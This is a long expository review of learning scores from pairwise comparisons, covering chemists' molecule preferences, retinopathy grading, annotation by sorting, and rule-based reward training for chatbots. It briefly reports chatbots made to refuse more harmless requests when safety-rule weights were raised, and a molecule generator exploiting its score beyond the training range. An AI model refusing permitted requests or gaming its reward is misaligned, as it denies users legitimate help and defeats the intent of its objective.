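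In a second test, the researchers checked whether the score could separate drugs from hypothetical molecules. They scored 732 approved drugs, 2,386 ChEMBL compounds in clinical development, and 8,616 molecules from databases of computer-enumerated structures. MolSkill clearly separated the first two groups from the third, while QED did so poorly.

Part of that difference comes from molecular size. The enumerated molecules were much smaller than the drugs, and QED tends to score large molecules lower, so it gave many real drugs poor scores. When the researchers removed the larger drugs and clinical compounds, QED separated the groups well. Among the smallest approved drugs, with about 17 atoms besides hydrogen, both measures were close to chance. MolSkill did better once the comparison included molecules with more than 30 such atoms. The test therefore shows that MolSkill handles large drugs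 better than QED, but it is weak evidence that MolSkill better captures what makes a molecule a good drug.

The most suggestive evidence is four molecules that Choung and colleagues picked from those that had passed Novartis's written filters but scored 9 or worse. A simple rule could have caught some of the faults, such as a nitro group on one molecule. But the molecules seemed unattractive mainly for more general reasons that are hard to define in a rule, such as being too complex, or combining great flexibility with too many different chemical features. The researchers chose and judged these examples themselves, so nobody knows how often other chemists would agree. They also propose learning "soft" versions of rule-based filters with the same method they used to score molecules.

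They also examined which parts of molecules went with good and bad scores. Nitrogen-containing rings that are common in modern drugs, such as pyrimidines and imidazoles, scored well, while long carbon chains, phenols and sugar-like structures scored badly. The scores reflect current taste in medicinal chemistry reasonably well, and they would favour new molecules that resemble existing drugs.

### Using the score to design molecules

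A function that can score any molecule can also guide a program that invents new ones. Choung and colleagues used a generator that writes molecules as strings of text, and repeatedly adjusted it to lower or raise the scores of the molecules it produced. Lowering the scores gave plausible molecules with a sensible mix of rings and other typical parts of drugs, while raising them gave molecules with long floppy chains and reactive groups.

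The researchers had to halt the generator's search near the edge of the range of scores found among the training molecules, which ran from about −9 to 9. When they let it go beyond that range, some of its molecules became odd and some of its strings no longer described a valid molecule. This is a small case of over-optimisation, which the researchers attribute to the generator exploiting the score in regions with no training examples. The scoring network gives every molecule a number, but the chemists' answers don't constrain that number for molecules unlike any they judged.

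Filtering is less risky because the molecules come from another source and the score only sorts them. According to Choung and colleagues, Novartis was already using MolSkill this way in 2023 to sort more computer-designed molecules and screening results than chemists could examine by hand.

### Preferred molecules and successful drugs

Every test of MolSkill's predictions measures whether they agree with chemists, not whether the molecules chemists prefer are more likely to become drugs. The vague question put to the chemists makes their preferences a less reliable guide to which molecules will succeed. On a real project, chemists know which protein the drug must act on and have data on how similar molecules behaved, and a molecule that looks poor in general may be the right one for that project.

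Lowe's favourite counterexample is metformin, a diabetes drug that has treated millions of patients. It is a small, strange-looking molecule full of nitrogen, and he has no doubt that he would reject it if he first saw it in a list of candidates. It is also lighter than the molecules MolSkill learned from, so MolSkill has no basis for scoring it. Lowe adds that chemists mostly agree about the molecules they accept and disagree about those they reject. When several of them review a list, each strikes out different molecules, and what remains is "the absolute safest, most boring structures". Kutchukian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the little agreement among chemists concerning undesirable fragments. In either case, a score trained on a group's choices reflects the group's shared prejudices as well as its knowledge.

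TD-Gammon overcame this problem by learning from the results of hundreds of thousands of games against itself, but a drug discovery program cannot produce results on that scale. Until far more results are available, chemists' judgements remain one of the few sources of information about which untested molecules deserve attention.

### More precise questions and named trade-offs

One way to avoid the vagueness of MolSkill's question is to ask a narrower one, as Tyrin, Boiko and colleagues did in *Digitization of molecular complexity with machine learning* (2025). They had chemists compare molecules by complexity, which Sheridan and colleagues had studied with ratings. Tyrin and colleagues argue that a scale from 1 to 5 cannot distinguish among very complex molecules, because they all get ratings near the top. More than 50 chemists made almost 295,000 comparisons, and the learned score ordered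 77.5% of test pairs correctly. As a check that did not depend on the chemists, the researchers replaced a hydrogen atom with a larger group, which should make a molecule more complex, and the score rose in 98.1% of cases. The molecule's weight influenced the score more than any other feature.

Another response is to ask about a particular project. In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022), a chemist first names the relevant properties and guesses a desirable range for each. The chemist then marks single molecules as good or not good for the project, and the program adjusts the ranges to fit these answers and generates new molecules to match. In simulations, fewer than 200 answers brought a clear improvement. Unlike comparisons, these answers depend on how strict the chemist is.

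Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, used comparisons to learn how a chemist trades one property against another during virtual screening. Part of the problem is cost. Screening usually includes docking, a computer simulation that estimates how tightly each molecule binds to the target protein, and docking a whole library takes a great deal of computing. Their system, CheapVS, tries to find good molecules while docking only a few. It works in rounds:

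1. The system docks a random 1% of a library of 100,000 molecules.
2. A chemist compares 200 pairs and sees each molecule's structure and properties. For EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs block, the properties were binding strength, weight, affinity for fat and how long the molecule lasts in the body.
3. The system fits a score to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.
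4. A second model predicts binding strength for molecules that the system has not yet docked. The system mostly picks molecules with high expected scores, plus a few at random in case the model is wrong.
5. It docks the chosen molecules, another 0.5% of the library, and the cycle repeats ten times.

By the end, the system had docked 6% of the library and one chemist had compared 2,200 pairs in about ten hours. The researchers had hidden 37 known drugs and late-stage candidates for EGFR in the library, and CheapVS found up to 16 of them. A random 6% would contain about two, and a search for binding strength alone found about eight. For DRD2, a protein in the brain, CheapVS found up to 37 of 58.

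Some of this success may come from the extra properties rather than the chemist's preferences. The search for binding strength ignored weight and the other properties, and the researchers had checked beforehand that those properties differed between drugs and other molecules. A fairer comparison would have used the same properties with a fixed formula. The known drugs also reflect earlier chemists' taste, and the participating chemist may have recognised some of them.

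The comparisons show why a fixed formula might fall short. On held-out pairs, a simple model that gave each property its own weight predicted 61% of the chemist's choices. Allowing for interactions among up to four properties raised this to 74%, and the Gaussian process reached 80%. The chemist could name every property, but how much each one mattered seemed to depend on the others. All the choices came from one chemist, which avoids conflicting tastes, but another chemist might make different trade-offs.

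### Language models and chemists' taste

In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models learn chemists' preferences from the large amount of chemistry in their training text, without being trained on comparisons. As part of ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, they gave models 1,000 of the pairs from the Novartis study and asked for the preferred molecule in each. The models' answers often matched the chemists' no better than random guesses would.

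The same models did very well on other chemistry questions. On a smaller set that 19 chemists also answered, the best model got almost twice as many right as the best chemist. Chemists disagree with each other, so no model could come close to matching all the preference pairs, but this cannot explain results near 50%, because MolSkill did much better after training on similar pairs. Mirza and colleagues suggest training language models on chemists' preferences. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

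*In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a 2025 perspective on molecule generators, sketches how a company could combine these ideas. Each week, a panel of chemists would compare pairs of generated molecules using a short list of criteria, including ease of synthesis and likely toxicity. The company would fit a score to their answers and train the generator to produce molecules that score higher. Fixed filters for known hazards would stay in place throughout, and the company would check whether deliberately bad molecules could get high scores.

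Moro (2026) argues in *The Chemical Imitation Game* that generators now routinely produce reasonable molecules that chemists can make, but that no single objective yet captures everything an experienced chemist weighs. He proposes a blind test in which an expert tries to tell a generator's molecules from those a chemist designed for the same purpose.

*From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) reports a small test in which four chemists saw 12 pairs of molecules. Each pair contained one molecule proposed by an AI agent and a similar existing compound, and the chemists tried to identify the AI's proposal. They did no better than chance, but their 48 answers were too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the AI's work. In 11 further questions, the chemists chose the best candidate for a stated goal from a set of unlabelled molecules. These came from a language model, an older generator or the existing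 compounds, and the chemists favoured none of the three sources.

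## Severity grades of an eye disease and the comparisons they imply

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of premature babies in which blood vessels grow abnormally in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Severe cases can detach the retina and cause blindness, but timely treatment can prevent this. Unlike the Novartis chemists, who had no official grades for promising molecules, doctors have a standard scale for this disease, but experienced specialists often disagree about where an eye belongs on it.

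Doctors look at how wide and twisted the vessels are and grade them as normal, pre-plus (abnormal but short of plus) or plus (definitely abnormal). *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues, 2026) describes plus disease as a sign that contributes directly to decisions about laser treatment or injections into the eye. A baby's treatment can therefore depend on where a doctor draws the line between two grades.

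### The cut-point model

Experts can give different grades even when they see the same thing. Suppose each image has a severity s, and an expert who looks at it perceives a severity x, which fluctuates around s as in Thurstone's model. The expert has two personal cut-points, c₁ and c₂, and reports:

- normal if x is below c₁
- pre-plus if x is at least c₁ but below c₂
- plus if x is c₂ or higher

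If the fluctuations follow a logistic curve, the chances are

P(plus) = σ(s − c₂)

P(pre-plus or plus) = σ(s − c₁)

If an image has a severity of 5 and an expert has cut-points at 3 and 6, the expert will grade it pre-plus or plus with probability σ(2) ≈ 88%, and plus with probability σ(−1) ≈ 27%. That leaves 61% for pre-plus alone and 12% for normal. A colleague who perceives severity equally well but has cut-points at 4 and 7 would call the same image plus 12% of the time and normal 27% of the time.

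Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), found this pattern among eight experts, each with more than ten years' experience, who graded a set of 100 images and a set of 34. When the researchers ranked the images by average grade, each expert moved from one grade to the next at a characteristic place in the ranking. A statistical model with one number for each image and one for each expert accounted for 82% of the variation in grades on the larger set and 66% on the smaller. Differences between the images probably explain much of that variation, but differences between the experts were also statistically significant.

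### From grades to pairs

Suppose one expert grades image A as plus and image B as pre-plus. The expert must have perceived A at or above the upper cut-point and B below it:

x(A) ≥ c₂ > x(B)

It follows that x(A) > x(B), whatever the value of c₂. When one expert gives two images different grades, a researcher can infer which image the expert judged more severe without knowing the expert's cut-points. This assumes that the cut-points did not change between the two gradings.

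An implied comparison can still be wrong because the expert's perception of severity fluctuates. Suppose A has a severity of 5, B has a severity of 4, and the expert's cut-points are 3 and 6. If the two perceptions fluctuate independently, the expert grades A higher 40% of the time, B higher 16% of the time and both the same 44% of the time. When the grades differ, their order is right about 71% of the time. A direct comparison based on the same perceptions would be right 66% of the time. The implied comparison is slightly more reliable because grades tend to differ when the perceived gap is large, but a direct comparison gives an answer for every pair.

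Equal grades imply no comparison between two images. If the cut-points are 3 and 6, images with perceived severities of 3.1 and 5.9 both get the grade pre-plus, so the grades alone don't show which is worse. Recording the pair as equally severe would train the model to treat a nearly normal eye and a nearly plus eye as alike.

Comparing grades from different experts is risky because their cut-points may differ. If one expert grades image A as plus and another grades image B as pre-plus, A is certain to have the higher perceived severity only if the first expert's upper cut-point is at least as high as the second's. Suppose the first expert's upper cut-point is 6 and the second's is 7. The first expert grades an image with severity 6.2 as plus, and the second grades an image with severity 6.8 as pre-plus, so the worse eye gets the lower grade. Comparing a plus from one expert with a normal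 from another is safer, since it requires only that the first expert's upper cut-point is no lower than the second's lower cut-point. To pool several experts' grades, researchers can form pairs separately within each expert's grades, or have the experts grade enough of the same images to estimate their cut-points.

Hanif, Yıldız and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Training Efficiency for Retinopathy of Prematurity Deep Learning Models*, used 100 images that show how many comparisons a set of grades contains. The images came from a research project called Imaging and Informatics in ROP, or i-ROP. Each had a single reference diagnosis, which combined the labels of three graders with the result of a direct examination of the eye. The reference diagnoses were normal for 54 images, pre-plus for 31 and plus for 15. Treating them as the grades of one judge gives these pairs:

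| Grades of the two images | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and pre-plus | 54 × 31 | 1,674 |
| Normal and plus | 54 × 15 | 810 |
| Pre-plus and plus | 31 × 15 | 465 |
| **Ordered by the grades** | | **2,949** |
| Both normal | 54 × 53 / 2 | 1,431 |
| Both pre-plus | 31 × 30 / 2 | 465 |
| Both plus | 15 × 14 / 2 | 105 |
| **Tied** | | **2,001** |

The 100 grades order about 60% of the 4,950 possible pairs and leave the other 2,001 tied. Direct comparisons can order the tied pairs, because an expert can say which of two pre-plus eyes looks worse. The 465 pre-plus ties probably matter most to doctors, since some of those eyes are close to plus and others are barely abnormal.

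A finer scale also produces fewer ties. In *Does field of view matter*, researchers asked experts to divide plus into three grades of increasing severity. If the 15 plus images fell evenly into the three grades, the number of tied pairs among them would drop from 105 to 30. But each extra grade adds a cut-point that experts may place differently.

A neural network can also learn to order images within a grade without any comparisons between them. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels* evaluates several ways to do this for medical images, including on 100 ranked retinopathy cases. The network computes its score from the image, so whatever it learns by separating the grades also affects the scores within each grade. If wider vessels distinguish plus from pre-plus, the network will tend to rank pre-plus images by vessel width too. The ranking will be wrong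 if the order within a grade depends on something that doesn't help separate the grades.

### How much experts agree on grades and on order

If experts mostly differ in their cut-points, they should agree more on which of two eyes is worse than on the grade of either. Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) tested this with six experts and 34 images in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a companion paper with the same main title. The experts' grades had a mean weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close, of only 0.27, with pairs of experts ranging from 0.06 to 0.63. The researchers then used Elo ratings to turn each expert's comparisons into a ranking. The mean correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.84, ranging from 0.74 to 0.93.

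These two figures are on different scales. Kappa falls when one expert consistently grades more severely than another, while a correlation between rankings does not change. Suppose two experts would rank nine images in the same order. One grades three as normal, three as pre-plus and three as plus, and the other grades six as normal, two as pre-plus and one as plus. They give the same grade to only four images, and their weighted kappa is 0.40, but their rankings have a correlation of 1. Even their grades, numbered 1 to 3, have a correlation of 0.79. So part of the rise from 0.27 to 0.84 could come from changing the statistic rather than from asking for comparisons.

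It would be fairer to convert each expert's grades into comparisons and use the same statistic for both. When Zhao and colleagues did this with paintings, their experts' kappa rose only modestly.

Measured agreement between experts can depend a lot on the choice of statistic. In *Artificial Intelligence for Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2022), 34 members of the committee behind the disease's international classification judged 30 images for plus disease. The mean weighted kappa between two experts was 0.67 and the mean correlation was 0.88. According to the methods section, both statistics come from the experts' grades, but the results section presents them as figures for "image comparison". If both do come from grades, grades alone gave a correlation as high as comparisons did in 2016.

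The committee's much higher kappa may also reflect easier images. Campbell and colleagues' experts matched the reference diagnosis on 80% to 94% of their set of 100 images, but on only 29% to 79% of their set of 34. The smaller set appears to be the same 34 images that Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues used.

Averaging grades over several experts recovers much of the order that comparisons provide. In the 2016 study, the ranking by average grade had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. Differences in the experts' cut-points help, because an image that five of six experts call plus is probably worse than one that only two call plus. The average is therefore a finer scale than any one expert's grades. Six grades for each of 34 images come to 204 judgements, whereas the images form 561 pairs. Comparisons therefore have their clearest advantage when only one or two experts are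 available.

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. Kian Ara and colleagues showed 30 single images to two ophthalmologists, who gave the same grade to 26 of them. Each ophthalmologist also repeated their grade on all ten images that they saw twice. But 18 of the images came from cases that a doctor had diagnosed as plus after seeing the full set of images, and the two ophthalmologists called 14 and 17 of those healthy, respectively. A single image may not show the abnormal vessels, and comparisons between single images would have the same weakness.

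### Training networks on grades or comparisons

Hanif and colleagues tested whether grades or comparisons are better for training a neural network to recognise the disease. They used the 100 i-ROP images, which 13 experts graded and five compared, and the committee's 30 images, which all 34 members graded and compared. One network learned to predict grades. The other had the paired design that Tesauro used for backgammon and used the Bradley–Terry model to learn severity scores from comparisons. Both started from the same image-recognition network.

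The researchers then tested the networks on 5,561 other images. They measured AUROC for separating normal eyes from abnormal ones and for separating plus from everything else.

With equal numbers of labels, the networks trained on comparisons did significantly better in both tasks and with both sets of training images. There were few labels, at most 312 from the i-ROP set and 204 from the committee's. Hanif and colleagues suggest that comparisons contain less noise because experts agree on them more.

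Another possible reason is that the comparisons covered more varied images. A network probably learns less from a thirteenth opinion on the same eye than from a first opinion on a new one. Thirteen experts graded each i-ROP image, so 156 grades cover only 12 images. Even if 13 experts had also judged every pair, 156 comparisons would cover 12 pairs, which could include up to 24 images.

With equal numbers of images, comparisons had a significant advantage only with the committee's set, where it was found with training sets of three and six images. Each network received all the available labels for its images, so the comparison network usually had more labels to learn from. It still showed no significant advantage with training sets of up to 24 i-ROP images.

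In both experiments the advantage shrank as the training sets grew. The researchers conclude that comparisons are most useful when data are scarce and that the two methods may perform similarly when data are plentiful. They repeated each experiment only three times, with different randomly chosen images, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also didn't measure which method produces the better network given the same amount of expert time. Most research teams have to decide how to use that time, and comparing every pair takes far more of it than grading every image.

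### Sorting to save comparisons

N images form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A thousand images form 499,500 pairs. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary if the expert is consistent, because judging A worse than B and B worse than C implies that A is worse than C.

A sorting algorithm uses this to choose each comparison based on the earlier answers. Suppose an expert has already ranked seven images and wants to add an eighth. The program first shows the new image beside the fourth in the ranking. If the new image looks worse, it belongs in the more severe half, so the program next shows it beside the middle image of that half. Placing the new image this way takes three comparisons instead of seven. Ranking N images takes roughly N log₂ N comparisons, or about 10,000 for a thousand images.

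In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) tried this with brain scans. Two technicians ranked 50 scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled them, once by comparing every pair and once with a sorting algorithm. One technician also sorted sets of 30 and 70.

| Scans | Comparisons for every pair | Comparisons with sorting |
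|---|---|---|
| 30 | 435 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 209 on average |
| 70 | 2,415 | 310 |

For 50 scans, sorting cut the more experienced technician's time from 25.1 minutes to 10.6. Time fell by less than the number of comparisons because each comparison took 3.2 seconds instead of 1.2. Jang and colleagues suggest that the technicians rushed when they knew they had 1,225 pairs to judge. With sorting, a larger share of the comparisons are also between similar scans, which may be harder. The two technicians' rankings agreed slightly better when they sorted than when they compared every pair (0.77 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two raters are too few to show that this holds generally.

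At this rate, sorting the 54 normal, 31 pre-plus and 15 plus images separately would take roughly 400 comparisons instead of 2,001.

A wrong answer affects the ranking more when the expert's answers are used to sort the images than when the expert compares every pair. If the expert wrongly judges the eighth image milder than the fourth during sorting, the program searches for its place in the wrong half of the ranking and never repeats that comparison. When the expert compares every pair, one wrong answer has little effect because each image also appears in many other pairs.

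*CSAW-M* (2021) describes how radiologists sorted mammograms by masking, which is how far the breast tissue could hide a cancer. In the early steps of each sort, where a mistake would do the most damage, the program showed the new image with two already-ranked images instead of one. This made the radiologists more consistent but required more comparisons, so the program switched to single comparisons for the later steps.

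Sorting still required too many comparisons for the project's main set of 10,020 mammograms, which form about 50 million pairs. The researchers instead divided the scale into eight levels and had radiologists compare each mammogram with reference images. Three comparisons were enough to find the level, because each one halved the number of levels left. The resulting grade depends less on a radiologist's personal cut-points, because everyone compares mammograms with reference images rather than with a remembered standard.

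### The severity score in use

The best-known severity score for retinopathy comes from the i-ROP project. According to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, a review, its program picks out the blood vessels in an image and uses a classification model to produce a score from 1 (no disease) to 9 (severe disease). A classification model gives each grade a probability, and a weighted average can turn those probabilities into a continuous score. For example, if normal counts as 1, pre-plus as 5 and plus as 9, an image with a 70% chance of pre-plus and a 30% chance of plus scores 6.2. Researchers can therefore build such a score from grades alone. In the 2022 committee study, the i-ROP score had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' average grade.

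Coyner, Young and colleagues tested whether seeing the score makes doctors more consistent (*Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Generated Vascular Severity Score Improved Plus Disease Diagnosis*, 2024). Eleven experts diagnosed 150 eye examinations, then diagnosed them again a month later with the score displayed. Their mean weighted kappa with the reference diagnosis rose from 0.69 to 0.81. This fits the cut-point model, since the score gives experts with different standards a common reference.

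The study had no group that repeated the task without the score, so practice may explain some of the gain. The reference diagnoses and the program both came from the i-ROP project, so experts who moved towards the program's score may have moved towards that project's standard of plus disease. That would help consistency, but it wouldn't show that the standard identifies the babies who most need treatment.

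In a larger trial, due to finish in March 2026, 16 doctors were to diagnose about 300 eyes with and without the score (registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, 2023). The program can also screen babies without a doctor. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2024) summarises a test on images from screening programmes at Stanford and at Aravind, an Indian eye-care network. For each examination, the program's sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it catches) and specificity (the share of other eyes it correctly passes) were both above 80%.

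The US Food and Drug Administration granted the program "breakthrough" status in January 2020 (*Tech that detects cause of preemie blindness gets federal nod*). That status can speed up a review but is not an approval. In November 2026, India's regulator approved a different program, Remidio's MediosHI ROP AI. *India approves world's first regulatory-approved AI for ROP screening* (India Education Diary, 2026) describes it as the first such program that any regulator has approved. If so, no regulator had approved the i-ROP program by then.

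The i-ROP developers' company, Siloam Vision, also supplies AI to a hospital in Mongolia through a project with the charity Orbis International. Retinal Physician's *Orbis Siloam First to Use AI to Screen Infants for ROP* reports more than 270 examinations of over 170 babies. A specialist still makes the decision, using the AI's output as guidance.

### Where to set the cut-point

Comparisons can rank babies' eyes by severity, but they can't show whether any baby needs treatment, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The ranked eyes could all be healthy, or all need laser treatment.

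Hanif and colleagues' networks produced scores from 0 to 1, and the researchers used 0.5 as the cut-point both between normal and abnormal and between pre-plus and plus. On a single severity scale, no eye could then be graded pre-plus, because every eye above 0.5 would be both abnormal and plus. The shared cut-point didn't affect their main results, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a clinic would need two different cut-points.

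A score that ranks eyes well can still lead to poor decisions if the cut-point doesn't suit its use. The best network that Kian Ara and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.929 on 98 images from eight babies. At a very low cut-point of 0.0184, it caught 50 of the 51 plus images but also flagged 25 of the 47 others. A higher cut-point would flag fewer images without plus disease but might miss more with it.

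The right balance depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If p is the probability that an eye has the disease, M is the harm of missing it and F is the harm of a false alarm, flagging the eye does less expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, doctors should flag any eye whose probability of being a case is above 1/51, or about 2%. A cut-point of 0.0184 would be reasonable if the network's output were an accurate probability and a miss were about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. The cut-point for referring a baby to a specialist should be lower than the one for treatment, because an unnecessary second examination does far less harm than unnecessary laser treatment.

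Comparisons can help doctors apply a cut-point consistently once somebody has chosen it. A committee could pick a reference image at the threshold for treatment and ask doctors whether each new eye looks worse. But the committee would have to choose that image based on evidence about how eyes of different severity fare with and without treatment.

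## Written rules turned into comparisons

Experts can write some of their standards as explicit rules, such as the filters that Novartis applied before its chemists compared molecules. MolSkill learned almost nothing about molecules that fail the filters, so its users have to run the filters first. To remove that step, Choung and colleagues suggest learning "soft" versions of the filters. A program would generate pairs of molecules, use the rules to pick the winner of each pair, and train a network like MolSkill's on the results. They did not test the idea, but developers of language models use similar methods.

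### Four ways to make pairs from rules

The simplest method pairs an item that passes a rule with one that fails it, and records the passing item as the winner. If a filter rejects molecules with a nitro group, any molecule without a nitro group beats any molecule with one. As with the grades for retinopathy, these pairs do not show which of two passing molecules is better.

Counting violations gives a finer order, in which a molecule with one fault ranks above one with two. If some faults are worse than others, the designer can weight them. With a weight of 3 for a reactive group and 1 for each minor fault, a molecule with two minor faults ranks above one with a reactive group. Somebody has to choose these weights, and written rules often don't specify them.

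Ranking the rules by importance means they don't need weights. Suppose a molecule should, from most to least important, have no toxic groups, be easy to make and be light. The program goes down the list and picks the molecule that does better on the first rule where the two differ. It therefore picks a heavy molecule with no toxic groups over a light one with a toxic group, however easy the light one is to make.

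Some rules, such as "choose the less harmful answer", are too vague for a program to check. A person or a language model can read two items and decide which follows the rule better. This is an ordinary pairwise comparison, except that the judge applies a written rule.

### What the learned score measures

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the Bradley–Terry model learns when a program picks the winner and the loser of each pair independently. Let p₊(A) be how common item A is among the passing items, which supply the winners, and p₋(A) how common it is among the failing items, which supply the losers. Then

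P(A wins and B loses) = p₊(A) × p₋(B)

P(B wins and A loses) = p₊(B) × p₋(A)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds that A beats B. In the Bradley–Terry model those odds are e raised to the gap s(A) − s(B), so the score must be

s(A) = log(p₊(A) / p₋(A))

plus an arbitrary constant. An item scores highly if it is much more common among passes than among fails.

Suppose a filter rejects molecules with reactive groups, and long carbon chains happen to occur in 10% of the molecules that pass and 50% of those that fail. If the network receives only whether a molecule has a long chain, it scores molecules with a chain at ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ −1.61 and the others at ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. The gap of 2.20 means the network predicts that a molecule without a chain will beat one with a chain 90% of the time, although the filter doesn't check for chains. The score measures how strongly an item's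 features are associated with passing, which can differ from how well the item follows the rule.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse. A designer who considers long chains undesirable but tolerable could choose winners and losers with these frequencies, which would train the network to apply a penalty of 2.20 to a long chain.

An ordinary classifier trained to separate passes from fails learns the same log ratio, up to a constant. Turning pass-fail labels into pairs therefore adds no information, but it puts them in the same form as chemists' choices, so one network can learn from both.

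If the network can detect the reactive group itself, the ratio gives a score of minus infinity, because no passing molecule has the group and p₊ is therefore zero. In training, the gap between the scores of passes and fails keeps growing unless the loss includes a penalty on large scores. Suppose a passing and a failing molecule score g/2 and −g/2, and the loss for the pair includes λ times the sum of their squared scores. The gap g that minimizes the loss is about 3.4 if λ is 0.01 and about 11.4 if λ is one millionth. The gap then depends on the penalty the developer chose, not on how serious the violation is.

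Designers can ensure independence by using separate generators for good and bad items. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be unsuitable when one item in a pair is an edited copy of the other. In the example above, however, if a program only adds a reactive group to a passing molecule, both molecules have the same carbon chain, so the network cannot learn to penalize the chain instead. But such pairs link only close variants and give little information about how unrelated molecules compare. In simulations, Pukdee and colleagues found that items were poorly linked when losers were far too easy or far too hard to tell from winners, and that poor linking was consistently accompanied by poor accuracy. A mixture of edited and independent pairs may therefore work better than either alone.

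### Vetoes and votes

A filter that rejects every molecule with a toxic group is a veto, because no merit can make up for a violation. A score that adds up merits and faults turns the veto into a penalty. If a toxic group subtracts 5 points and the molecule's other features add 6 points more than those of a non-toxic rival, the toxic molecule scores 1 point higher. The training pairs may contain no such case, but a program that searches for high-scoring molecules can find one.

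A weighted sum can preserve a priority order among a few yes-or-no rules. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, passing the top rule outweighs passing both of the others. But if a lower-ranked merit has no upper limit, enough of it can outweigh the top rule, whatever finite weight that rule has. When a violation must never get through, it is safer to check for it separately, as the 2025 perspective on molecule generators recommends for known hazards.

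Combining rules by majority vote creates another problem. Suppose three rules rank three items as follows:

- Rule 1: A, then B, then C
- Rule 2: B, then C, then A
- Rule 3: C, then A, then B

A beats B under rules 1 and 3, B beats C under rules 1 and 2, and C beats A under rules 2 and 3. These majority choices form a cycle that no score can reproduce. If the three pairs are equally common in the training data, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Adding up each item's points before comparing the items avoids the cycle. If each rule gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, every item gets 3 points, which correctly shows that the rules together favour none of them.

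### A language model as the judge

At the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers, without collecting any human judgements of harm. They wrote 16 principles for comparing answers. One of them tells the judge to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The training had four steps:

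1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote its answers according to randomly chosen principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt.
3. Another language model received both answers and one principle, picked at random, and chose the answer that followed the principle better.
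4. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the chatbot further.

In step 3, the researchers recorded the probability that the judge gave to each answer, which worked much better than recording only the winner. If the judge gives one answer a probability of 70%, the reward model's target for the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, whereas the target for a certain win is infinite. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap for a single comparison at ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, improved the chatbot's behaviour.

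Picking a principle at random for each pair works like a vote, because over many similar pairs, the share an answer wins is about the share of principles that favour it. Strongly conflicting principles could therefore produce the cycle described above. The 16 principles overlapped a good deal, which makes such a cycle less likely. Bai and colleagues found that using all of them gave a more robust reward model than using one.

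Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the human judgements used for training were collected before that instruction, when crowdworkers often rewarded evasion. The experiment shows that a short list of principles can replace a large set of human labels, but part of the improvement may come from the change in instructions.

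Training for too long made the chatbot harsh or formulaic. Its answers to most of the provocative prompts included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers seemed to help, and was far quicker than collecting new human judgements.

### Rules as part of the reward

General principles leave the judge to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed system, in which OpenAI broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". Rules then sorted answers into tiers. When the chatbot should refuse a request, a brief, polite refusal was ideal, a judgmental refusal was worse, and an answer with the forbidden content was worst.

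A language model estimated the probability φ that each statement was true, and the system added a weighted sum of these to the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers from different tiers for each of about 6,700 conversations. Any two answers from different tiers form a comparison. The loss for each comparison was

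loss = max(0, 1 − (total reward of better answer − total reward of worse answer))

This loss falls to zero once the better answer leads by 1, so training does not push the gap any wider. Each type of response had only about 20 weights to fit, so around 300 conversations per type were enough. People labelled only 518 answers, and the researchers used these labels to refine the instructions for the language model that checked the statements. The largest model judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%.

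The system adds the rules to the reward model's score, so a ban on forbidden content lowers a response's score but doesn't rule the response out. When the researchers set the rules' weights by hand, multiplying them by ten made the chatbot safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

Researchers who knew the policy well then judged answers from three chatbots. F1 combines the other two percentages and is low if either is low.

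| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety judgements | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
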